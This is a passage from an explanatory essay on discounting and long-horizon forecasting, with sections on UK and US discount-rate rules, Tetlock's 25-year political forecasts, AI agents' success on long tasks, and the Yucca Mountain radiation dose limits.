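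A low discount rate can have a similar effect. Weitzman's *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* combines fat-tailed temperatures with uncertainty about pure time preference. The fat tail comes from feedbacks, in which warming causes more warming. If each degree causes a further f degrees, the initial warming is multiplied by 1/(1 − f), which is 2.5 at f = 0.6 and 100 at f = 0.99. Even a tiny probability that f is near 1 therefore allows extreme temperatures.

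A constant loss of 1 a year, discounted forever at rate r, adds up to 1/r. If r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1% and 2%, the average total is 158. Lowering the bottom of the range to 0.001% raises the average to 380, and lowering it to zero makes the average infinite. A model that stops after 125 years can't give a total above 125, so the choice of final year can hide how much the result depends on the lowest rates.

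The economist William Nordhaus replied that the infinite loss appears only under restrictive assumptions, namely that the tail is fat enough and that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the second implies that society would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, and people do not behave that way. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for posterity*, also hold that not even human extinction merits infinite negative utility, though they favor lower discount rates for the far future.

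Nordhaus's reply convincingly answers the claim of an infinite loss, but the result still depends on the cap. Pannell Discussions' *Weitzman discounting* (2019) quotes Weitzman's modest later conclusion that the possibility of catastrophe should make economists less confident in cost-benefit analyses of climate change.

The argument about missing data matters more for confidence discounting than the argument about infinity. Having only four observations raised the chance of an extreme result more than ten-thousandfold. An analyst who multiplies the estimated risk by a low confidence factor because the data are sparse lowers the estimate, even though the lack of data raised the risk.

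### British and American rules

Britain adopted declining discount rates in 2003. HM Treasury's schedule started at 3.5% and fell to 3% in year 31 and 2.5% in year 76. Since 2018, the Treasury's present value calculations have stopped at 125 years. In 2026, following a review by Freeman and Groom, the government lowered the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). The review recommends 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76.

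Freeman and Groom based the decline on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. It came from uncertainty about whether the economy might enter a long period of slow growth, the kind of lasting uncertainty that Weitzman's result requires. Ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and brief to produce much of a decline. Their safe rate falls by 0.75 percentage points over a century and little after that, so the effect is much smaller than in the example with 1% and 5%. They also subtract half a percentage point from the safe rate at every distance to allow for rare economic disasters.

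Beyond 125 years, they recommend that officials analyze the effects on people's welfare directly instead of applying a discount rate, because small errors in the rate compound into huge differences over such long periods. The method would change at year 125, but later outcomes would still count. They single out nuclear decommissioning as a case that needs this treatment.

The United States has moved back to higher, constant rates. Circular A-4, the government's guide to analyzing regulations, set rates of 3% and 7% in 2003. A revision in November 2023 lowered the default to 2%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the revision used almost the same method as in 2003 with newer data. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the government withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which lets agencies test a lower positive rate as well when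 a rule has important effects on later generations.

In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, Vought (2025) revoked the 2023 guidance for public spending programs and restored the 1992 version. The government still updates one set of rates every year, but they do not apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment (Office of Management and Budget, *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs*).

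The table shows how much a harm of 1 million in year 100 counts today under each set of rates:

| Rule | Present value |
|---|---|
| UK, schedule before the 2026 change | 50,800 |
| UK, Freeman and Groom's proposal | 77,800 |
| UK, their proposal for social insurance projects | 339,000 |
| US, 2023 default of 2%, held constant (withdrawn) | 138,000 |
| US, 3% (restored in 2025) | 52,000 |
| US, 7% (restored in 2025) | 1,150 |

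The two discount rates now in force in the United States give present values that differ by a factor of 45 for a harm in year 100. An agency that reports both results shows that range. Averaging the rates to 5% gives a present value of 7,600 for the harm, while averaging the two present values gives 26,600.

The American rules set no fixed final year, while Britain's stop at year 125. Federal estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, used models that ran to the year 2300. ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric* describes how the White House has since moved away from that measure. When an agency leaves the damage from emissions out of its analysis, the discount rate and final year don't affect how much that damage counts.

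## How fast accuracy falls: 25-year political forecasts and long AI tasks

Averaging over several possible rates of decline, as climate economists do, helps only if we know which rates are plausible. Freeman and Groom could base their rates on nearly two centuries of British consumption data. To estimate rates for a confidence factor, we would need a large collection of old forecasts, each with a stated probability and a deadline that has passed.

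Few records show how the accuracy of forecasts falls as they look further ahead. The best one covers 25 years of political forecasts, in which accuracy fell much faster for one subject than for another. Researchers have far more data on how often AI agents complete long tasks, but completing tasks is a different skill from forecasting, and researchers still disagree about the pattern by which success rates fall as tasks get longer.

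### Scoring forecasts of events that accumulate

Researchers often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome x:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

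The score is misleading when forecasts are about whether something will happen by a deadline, because more of these events will have happened by a later deadline. Suppose that 1 of 42 countries builds a nuclear weapon within five years, and 5 of the 42 do so within 25. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for each period, b, and gives every country that probability scores b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.02 for the five-year forecasts and 0.10 for the 25-year ones. The 25-year score is more than four times as bad, although the forecaster knows as much about the later date as about the earlier one.

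The useful comparison is therefore between a forecaster's error and that of a base-rate forecast for the same date. A forecaster with half the base-rate error has real information about which countries are dangerous, even if both errors are large.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

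The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy. Four forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as experts on proliferation, and nine in 1997 counted as experts on borders. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
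| **Proliferation:** share that happened | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Brier score, base-rate forecast | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Brier score, non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Brier score, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Borders:** share that happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Brier score, base-rate forecast | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Brier score, non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

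The base-rate forecast had an unfair advantage because it used frequencies that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Even so, the proliferation experts had only half as much error as the base-rate forecast at 25 years. On borders, the forecasters' error was a third lower than the base-rate forecast's at 5 years but only about an eighth lower at 25, and experts did no better than other forecasters.

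Tetlock and colleagues estimate that forecasters' Brier scores worsened by 0.005 a year for borders and 0.002 a year for proliferation. The base-rate forecast's score worsened by about 0.08 between year 5 and year 25 in both subjects, so the accumulation of events does not explain why forecasters' scores worsened 2.5 times as fast for borders.

On proliferation, the experts distinguished countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't at least as well at 25 years as at 5. For the 5-year deadline, they gave an average probability of 58% to countries that went nuclear in time and 3% to the others. For the 25-year deadline, the averages were 72% and 9%, so the gap widened from 55 points to 63. Under an exponential confidence factor, the gap would shrink steadily. It did shrink for non-experts forecasting borders, from 33 points to 27, though it was wider at 10 years than at 5.

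Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes. They also think the answers to a few questions might reproduce most of the experts' judgments, such as whether a country has an active weapons program and whether it believes its survival is at stake. Those answers change slowly, so the answers from 1997 were still useful for forecasting 2022.

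All the proliferation events came from three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. To check how much the result depended on luck, the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, and the experts' lead grew slightly. A wider arms race in the Middle East would have narrowed that lead but not eliminated it.

In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 on the war questions against 0.73 for the non-experts. Twenty-five years without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about who judges catastrophes well.

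The Brier score is a poor measure for forecasts of extreme risks. If a catastrophe happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.98, hardly worse than the 0.81 for a forecast of 10%. The logarithmic score, −ln(f) for an event that happens, gives penalties of 4.6 and 2.3, and Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for extreme risks. Their own data could not show such differences, however, because forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so chances of one in thirty and one in a million were both recorded as zero. Zeros made up 65% of the answers.

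The forecasters themselves caused part of the error at long range. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every time range, with the largest gain at 25 years, where Tetlock and colleagues think much of the disagreement was random noise. Anyone who fitted a confidence factor to individual forecasts would mistake this noise for a limit on what anyone can know.

They also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. By this projection, border forecasts become as bad as answering 50% every time soon after year 50, while the proliferation experts still do better than that at year 100. The curve is based on three forecast lengths, and it lets the error climb toward 1, the score for being certain and wrong every time. But a forecaster who falls back on a good base rate never averages worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

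### From one period's risk to the risk over many

If an event has a probability p in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it never happens in T periods is (1 − p)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is the rest:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^T

A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war compounds to 63.4% over a century. Someone who adds up the yearly risks gets 100%, and someone who ignores the length of time gets 1%. Discounting each year's contribution by a confidence factor of 0.95 per year would cut the 63.4% to 16%.

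Tetlock and colleagues tested whether forecasters followed the formula by calculating the 10-year and 25-year forecasts that each person's 5-year forecast implied, then comparing these with the person's actual answers. A 5-year forecast of 20% implies 36% after ten years and 67% after 25. The actual answers differed from the formula by 8 percentage points on average, and from simple addition by 10. When the 5-year forecast was 10% or more, most of the later answers were lower than the formula implied. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula.

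If a forecaster estimates a risk at 10% over five years but only 20% over 25, when the formula for constant risk gives 41%, they have roughly halved the long-range risk without deciding to discount it. Tetlock and colleagues suspect anchoring, the habit of staying too close to one's initial estimate. They also consider whether the formula was wrong because border risks were not constant, but reject that explanation for 1997 to 2022.

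Of the border questions, 10% actually came true within five years. At a constant risk, that would imply 41% after 25 years, but only 23% did. Either the risk fell over time, or the borders differed so much that the least stable ones changed early and left the safer ones behind. In the second case, the formula holds for each border but overstates the total when applied to the average risk. Forecasters who adjusted too little still underestimated border changes at 25 years, by 3 percentage points.

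### Metaculus and PredictionBook

Metaculus and PredictionBook, two websites where hobbyists make forecasts, have thousands of questions instead of a few dozen, but most don't look as far ahead. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analyzed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, made between a day and ten years ahead.

As expected, forecasts on the same question were generally more accurate when made closer to its resolution. Across different questions, this pattern disappeared or reversed. On PredictionBook, questions that took longer to resolve had slightly better scores, with a correlation of −0.05 between time to resolution and error. On Metaculus, the correlation was −0.01, which could easily be chance.

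These results are compatible because people ask different kinds of questions about different dates. Whether it will rain tomorrow is harder to predict than whether France will move its capital within ten years, even though the rain forecast improves as tomorrow approaches. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In a simulated policy, the harm in year 60 is further off than the harm in year 5 and is usually also a different kind of event, so a discount factor that depends only on distance cannot account for the difference in kind.

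niplav also tried to find the distance at which forecasts become no better than guessing. For all PredictionBook forecasts taken together, an exponential curve put it at 75 days and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, put it at 18 years. When niplav fitted curves to each PredictionBook question and averaged the results, the exponential gave 123 years and the logistic about 10²¹ years. The data were the same each time, so the choice of curve largely determined the answer.

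A 2021 analysis by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found a bias that grew with distance. On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters expected, especially on questions with a long wait. For PredictionBook forecasts more than five years ahead, the best straight-line correction was:

corrected forecast = 0.86 × forecast − 0.11

This turns a forecast of 60% into 41%, while the correction for forecasts less than a year ahead would turn it into 55%. Many of the questions were about whether some interesting change would happen, and forecasters may have neglected how rarely such changes happen.

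The result is the best evidence here for marking distant forecasts down instead of shrinking them toward a base rate, because shrinkage would raise low forecasts, while this correction lowers all of them. But it turns a 10% forecast into −2%, so it doesn't work for the small probabilities that matter most for severe harms, and Rethink Priorities advises against relying on it. It also doesn't fit Tetlock's forecasters, whose 25-year forecasts were 6 percentage points too high on proliferation and 3 too low on borders. Marking every forecast down would have improved their accuracy on proliferation but worsened it on borders.

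### Old forecasts and open questions

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser tried to check predictions made decades earlier for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. He concluded that we can learn little from old forecasts.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to check. A forecast from 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define reliable. Others are precise but can't be checked well because good data is lacking, such as a forecast from 1980 that 400 cities would have a million inhabitants by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a record of 50% correct could mean excellent judgment or terrible overconfidence. They seldom had much incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check.

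Muehlhauser also found few comparisons with a simple method, such as extending the current trend, so it was hard to tell how difficult the questions were. Where one group did better than another, the reason was usually unclear from the studies. The questions often had little in common with those a grant-maker faces. Each of these gaps would also undermine a confidence factor based on old forecasts, which needs probabilities, outcomes and a base rate for comparison.

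Bernard and Vivalt discuss long-range forecasting in *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?*, a chapter in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay responding to the chapter, they think nonlinear change and incomplete data make it hard to forecast decades or centuries ahead.

Under the insurers' credibility formula, the weight a projection deserves depends heavily on how fast its errors grow. If the variance of those errors grows in proportion to time and equals the natural variance of outcomes at year τ, the weight at year t is 1/(1 + t/τ). With τ at 25 years, the weight is 50% at year 25 and 20% at year 100. An exponential decline that also passes through 50% at year 25 would leave only 6% at year 100, but it would require the error variance to grow roughly exponentially, as it can in chaotic systems such as the weather.

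Some economic series do support an exponential factor, provided it shrinks toward the right value. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* compares six statistical models on ten variables from many countries. For variables that tend to return to a stable average, a simple model called AR(1) gave reasonably well-calibrated ranges 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning that outcomes fell inside the stated ranges about as often as they should. If x is today's value, m the long-run average and a the share of the gap that remains each year, its central forecast for year h is:

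forecast = m + a^h × (x − m)

The factor a^h is an exponential confidence discount, but it applies to the difference from the average. Far into the future, the forecast is therefore the average, with a wide range around it.

Forecasters have no long record to fit for questions about disasters that would change the whole world. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of catastrophes by 2100 and of many nearer events. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

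Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much better than the typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

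The large errors included both underestimates and overestimates of progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Discounting every projected change would have improved the hydrogen forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse.

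Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, so the tournament gives little guidance on whose long-range estimates deserve more weight. If the best short-range forecasters had been more or less worried than the others, that would have been some reason to move towards their view. The 38 questions were also a limited test, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

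### Failure rates on long AI tasks

AI agents also do worse as tasks get longer, and researchers can repeat tests of this thousands of times. METR, which tests AI models, ran agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and related fields, and compared their success with how long each task takes a person. It measures progress by the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents might have a half-life, like a radioactive element. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed a constant hazard rate for each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. If T is the length of task with 50% success, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

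success = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. We would expect this if a task consisted of many equally risky steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

The formula fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. It implies that an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 32% as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR's estimate was 25%, or 15 minutes against 59. People did not fit the pattern. They had about a 50% success rate at an hour and a half, which would mean 0.4% at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord gives 6.25% for twelve hours, which is the figure for six.)

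Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to a later version of the data:

success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ is smaller, and rises if κ is larger. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

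The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than those an agent completes half the time. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would complete 0.4% of eight-hour tasks with a constant hazard and 9% with κ = 0.6. With κ = 0.6, it would also fail more often on tasks of a few minutes.

Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but their estimates differ widely at high reliability. In Ord's comparison, the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time is twenty times as long under METR's curve as under Hamilton's.

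In November, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the hazard in such data may appear to fall only because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and the hazard within each task is constant. The overall success rate is 47% for one-hour tasks and 44% for two-hour tasks. It drops so little in the second hour because almost all the hard tasks fail within the first. The combined curve flattens for the same reason that Weitzman's average discount factor does. Ord had warned of this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

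Zhao proved that the problem is general. If a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 describes the pooled results, the hazard within individual tasks could have any κ of 0.6 or more. It might therefore be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind would not help determine which.

Running the same task twice can help show whether the hazard is constant within tasks. If it is, an agent's chance of completing a one-hour task twice equals its chance of completing a two-hour task once. This is true for both easy and hard tasks, so it is also true for their average. If the chance of two successes instead matches the single-run success rate at an hour and a half, the hazard must be rising within tasks. If it matches the rate at three hours, the hazard must be falling.

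When Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data set, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer data set, they did so for nine of ten strong models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

These findings depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Repeated runs must be independent, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and a long task must behave like a short one that continues. If long tasks are harder per minute, the hazard would appear to rise even if agents never got worse during a task.

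Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, avoided some of these problems by using artificial tasks with an exact number of steps. Across 10,664 runs, nine models kept track of account balances, followed a changing variable, edited short strings of text or searched along a hidden chain. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared three shapes of decline. A geometric decline, in which the chance of success is the same at every step, fitted best in 28. In the other eight, accuracy was nearly perfect up to a certain task length and then collapsed.

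The chain task shows that accuracy can fall sharply with little warning. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, succeeded in every run of 2 or 4 steps, 87% of runs with 8 steps and 13% of runs with 16. If the failure rate per step had stayed constant, 87% success at 8 steps would have meant 76% at 16.

Even a good geometric fit does not prove that the failure rate is constant. In Mittal's long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, because a model that made one mistake rarely recovered. The geometric curve fitted better than the two alternatives, a sudden threshold and a straight-line decline, but a more flexible curve might have fitted better still. All the models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, whose accuracy may fall differently.

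Completing a task differs from forecasting because an agent that fails one essential step fails the whole task, so its success rate can fall to zero. A forecaster who loses track of events can still use a base rate, and errors in a forecast sometimes cancel out. The length of a task in working hours is also unrelated to how many years ahead an event lies. The closest connection is with a language model that writes out a simulation step by step, since this is itself a long task, but even a model that made no mistakes in the steps could be wrong about the world.

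Exponential decline is a reasonable starting assumption when every step must succeed and all steps are equally risky. But even for AI tasks, with thousands of repeated runs, researchers cannot yet say whether the failure rate rises, falls or stays the same as a task goes on. Nobody can rerun a sixty-year projection, so it will be much harder to establish how confidence in it should change over time.

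Two confidence curves that reach 50% at the same time can still differ on whether early or late harms count for more, because their shapes differ. In the sixty-year example, a yearly factor of 0.95 cuts confidence to 50% after 13.5 years, and the late harm counts as 4.6 against 7.6 for the early ones. With a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 that also reaches 50% after 13.5 years, the late harm counts as 18 and the early ones as 6.8.

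## Yucca Mountain: a 10,000-year limit and a later peak in risk

Tetlock's longest political forecasts looked 25 years ahead, but American regulators had to decide how far to trust million-year projections for a nuclear waste repository planned under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Their first rule limited radiation doses for only the first 10,000 years, although the developer expected doses to peak after about 400,000 years. The replacement rule set a looser limit for the later period, so late doses count for less than early ones, but a large enough peak would still break the limit.

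### From a corroding container to a dose

The federal appeals court ruling in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2004) describes the planned repository at Yucca Mountain. It would hold up to 70,000 metric tons of waste, 90% of it from commercial power plants, in tunnels 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. Metal containers under drip shields would keep water off the waste, and the rock would slow and dilute whatever leaked. The waste includes neptunium-237, which has a half-life of over two million years, so at least 87% of the neptunium would remain after 400,000 years.

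The Department of Energy would build and run the repository, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the dose limits, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether the repository would meet them.

The Department simulates the repository because nobody can test it over such periods. The EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) explains the first step, in which analysts list everything that could affect the repository, such as corrosion, earthquakes, volcanoes and a wetter climate, then drop whatever is too unlikely or makes too little difference. Each simulation run draws a value for every uncertain quantity, such as the speed of corrosion, from a range of plausible values.

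During a run, the containers eventually corrode, or an earthquake damages them. Water dissolves some of the waste and carries it down to the groundwater, which takes thousands of years to reach the nearest farming area, about 18 kilometers to the south. The program then calculates the yearly dose to an imaginary resident who eats local food and drinks two liters of the groundwater a day, the amount specified in *The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Public Health and Safety Standards* (Clark, 2009). Many runs give a range of possible doses for each year.

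The doses are in millirem. Natural radiation gives the average American about 300 millirem a year.

### The 10,000-year limit and the court ruling

In 1992 Congress ordered the EPA to base its limits on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. In its 1995 report, the Academy recommended applying the limit at the time of peak risk, which it warned might be tens to hundreds of thousands of years away. According to the report's full text, the Academy's committee considered the available models imperfect but adequate for estimating the maximum risk while the geology stayed stable, which at Yucca Mountain meant about a million years.

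The committee thought that nobody could predict human behavior more than a few decades ahead, or at most a few centuries, and recommended assuming present-day conditions instead. The projection for the year 5,000 is therefore fairly reliable about the rock, but it is almost no guide to how people will live then.

In 2001 the EPA set a limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years. The Department of Energy also had to calculate the later peak dose and publish it in an environmental impact statement, but no limit applied to it, so no peak, however high, could have stopped the license. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* (2008) records that the Department had projected a peak after about 400,000 years.

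The EPA gave five reasons for stopping at 10,000 years:

- It used the same period for other long-lived hazardous waste.
- Its general rules for nuclear waste used that period too.
- So did many other countries.
- No radiation program had ever regulated up to the time of peak dose, and a shorter period would focus attention on things people can control, such as the design.
- Projections of human exposure become very uncertain over longer periods.

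Under a 10,000-year cut-off, however, replacing a container that lasts 9,000 years with one that lasts 11,000 could turn a failing repository into a passing one, even if people eventually received the same dose. The Academy had quoted an earlier study's complaint that the time limit "makes compliance rather easy".

Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period on narrow grounds. The law required limits "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's advice, and the EPA had rejected its central recommendation. The judges did not find that 15 millirem was unsafe or that a cut-off is always wrong. They suggested the case might have gone differently if the EPA had started from the peak dose and then adjusted the rule for policy reasons.

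The EPA had also relied on the Academy's doubts about predicting human behavior. The court replied that the Academy had rejected the cut-off despite those doubts. Such doubts would also be a strange reason to choose 10,000 years, since human behavior becomes unpredictable within the first few centuries.

### A looser limit for later years

EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2005) proposed adding a second limit of 350 millirem a year, from year 10,000 to year one million. This was roughly the difference between natural radiation in Colorado and in Amargosa Valley, the community nearest the site. A future resident would therefore receive no more radiation in total than people in Colorado receive today.

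After heavy criticism, the final rule of 2008 lowered the later limit to 100 millirem. Many countries use the same figure to limit a person's total exposure from man-made sources, excluding medical and occupational ones. NRC's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) then added a limit for the later period to the licensing rules.

| Rule | First 10,000 years | From 10,000 to one million years |
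|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 15 millirem | No limit |
| 2005 proposal | 15 millirem (mean) | 350 millirem (median) |
| 2008 | 15 millirem (mean) | 100 millirem (mean) |

The EPA equates a dose of 15 millirem with a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 116,000, and 100 millirem with a risk of about 1 in 17,000.

The EPA justified the looser limit mainly on the grounds that uncertainty grows over time. To measure this growth, the agency built a simplified model of the site in which just enough containers failed to produce an average dose of 15 millirem in year 10,000. It then ran the model to the peak dose with no further failures. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated doses became about 100 times as wide. The EPA concluded that such a model cannot reliably distinguish small differences in dose, and that a limit of 15 millirem would therefore require more than science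 can provide.

The test is less decisive than it sounds, because the range would also widen a hundredfold if every dose grew a hundredfold. However, the model left out later container failures, which the EPA considers the largest source of uncertainty.

Even if the uncertainty grows that much, Parfit's objection applies, because a given dose is no less harmful to the person who receives it. Makhijani and Smith (2005), in *Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Proposed Rule*, made a similar objection on behalf of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research. They calculated that 350 millirem a year over a lifetime would cause cancer in about one person in 36, which is higher than the 1 in 250 risk an EPA official had called unacceptable in another case. They also thought it unfair for the present generation to get the electricity while distant generations bear the greatest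 risk.

Makhijani and Smith proposed a constant limit between 10 and 25 millirem. They wanted the Department to handle uncertainty by using cautious values for the important quantities after year 10,000, as France does. Uncertainty would then make the test harder to pass, whereas loosening the limit to allow for uncertainty makes it easier.

Analysts can also be too cautious. If they set ten independent quantities at values that each have only a 10% chance of being exceeded, the chance that all ten are at least that bad is one in ten billion. Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, testified to the Senate that keeping the 15-millirem limit for a million years could be too cautious, because the imaginary resident already lives where the groundwater is most contaminated, and a higher limit was one way to avoid that.

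Other countries treat the period after 10,000 years differently. France applies a limit of 25 millirem for at least 10,000 years, then keeps the same figure as a reference value and gives more weight to qualitative evidence. Switzerland, according to Clark, applies a limit of 10 millirem with no end date.

The 2008 rule also kept part of the old cut-off. It lets analysts leave out an event or process that makes no significant difference to doses in the first 10,000 years. The EPA noticed that this could exclude ordinary corrosion, which matters little at first but will certainly happen and will eventually destroy the containers, so it required the Department to include corrosion, along with earthquakes, volcanoes and climate change. Analysts could still leave out a slow process that the EPA didn't name.

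Analysts may also ignore any event with less than a one in 100 million chance of happening each year. An event at that limit has a one in 10,000 chance of happening over 10,000 years, but a 1% chance over a million years. Published estimates of the yearly chance that a volcano will disrupt the repository range from about one in two billion to one in a million. The highest estimate implies a 1% chance over 10,000 years and a 63% chance over a million years, while the lowest implies a 0.05% chance over a million years.

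### Mean and median doses

The 2005 proposal would have judged the later period by the median dose, the middle one when all the runs are ranked by dose. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs give a dose of 50 millirem in year 400,000, and that the containers do badly in the other 40, which give 2,000. The median is 50, below a limit of 350, but the mean is 830. If the dose in the 40 bad runs rose to 20,000, the median would still be 50.

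The EPA preferred the median because a few extreme runs can move the mean far from most of the results, especially when analysts have made many cautious assumptions. If 99 runs give 50 millirem and one gives 50,000, the mean is about 550, and the repository fails even though 99% of the runs are well below the limit. But the EPA treats cancer risk as proportional to dose, so the resident's overall risk depends on the mean, and the single bad run accounts for 91% of it. If a run is implausible, analysts should correct the assumptions behind it rather than use the median, which would be just as insensitive to a plausible extreme run.

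The choice between the median and the mean made a large difference at Yucca Mountain. The State of Nevada (2005) pointed out that the mean in the Department's simulations was nearly three times the median, so a limit of 350 millirem a year on the median was equivalent to about 1,000 on the mean. The simulations suggested a median peak of around 300, which would narrowly meet the 350 limit, and a mean of nearly 900, which would not. Makhijani and Smith put the 95th percentile at about 2,000, nearly six times the limit, so one run in twenty would have given an even higher dose.

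The final rule uses the mean throughout, as the Academy had recommended. Because analysts average the runs year by year, the mean can also hide high doses that occur at different times in different runs. Suppose each of ten runs contains a thousand-year period with a dose of 500 millirem, at a different time in each run. The mean never rises above 50, so the repository meets a limit of 100, although in every run some generations receive 500. For a person living at a known date, 50 is the correct average. Judging how bad the worst period could be also requires the highest dose from each run.

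### A new estimate of 2 millirem

The Department applied for a license in June 2008. The Congressional Research Service reports that by then the Department's estimate of the highest mean dose had fallen to about 2 millirem a year. This was far below the new limit of 100, and also below 15.

If Nevada's figures were right, the estimated peak had fallen by a factor of more than 400 in about three years. The mountain had not changed, so the drop must have come from changes to the design or the model. This gives some support to the EPA's view that such projections are not precise enough to distinguish 15 millirem from 100. If the model is wrong by as much as the estimate changed, a dangerous repository could meet either limit.

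The Department warned that its estimate could change if its assumptions were successfully challenged during licensing. Those about the containers were the most obvious ones to challenge. The State of Nevada objected that the Department had tested the containers' metal only for short periods in laboratories, and that the peak could come much earlier if the containers corroded faster than expected. The EPA agreed that the estimates of container life relied heavily on extrapolating from laboratory tests.

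The NRC accepted the application for review in 2008, and its staff later completed a technical evaluation. Reviewers can examine the data, assumptions and models, but they cannot compare the projected doses with real ones. EPA's web page *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, last updated in March 2026, still describes the repository as a proposal and lists the 2008 limits as current.

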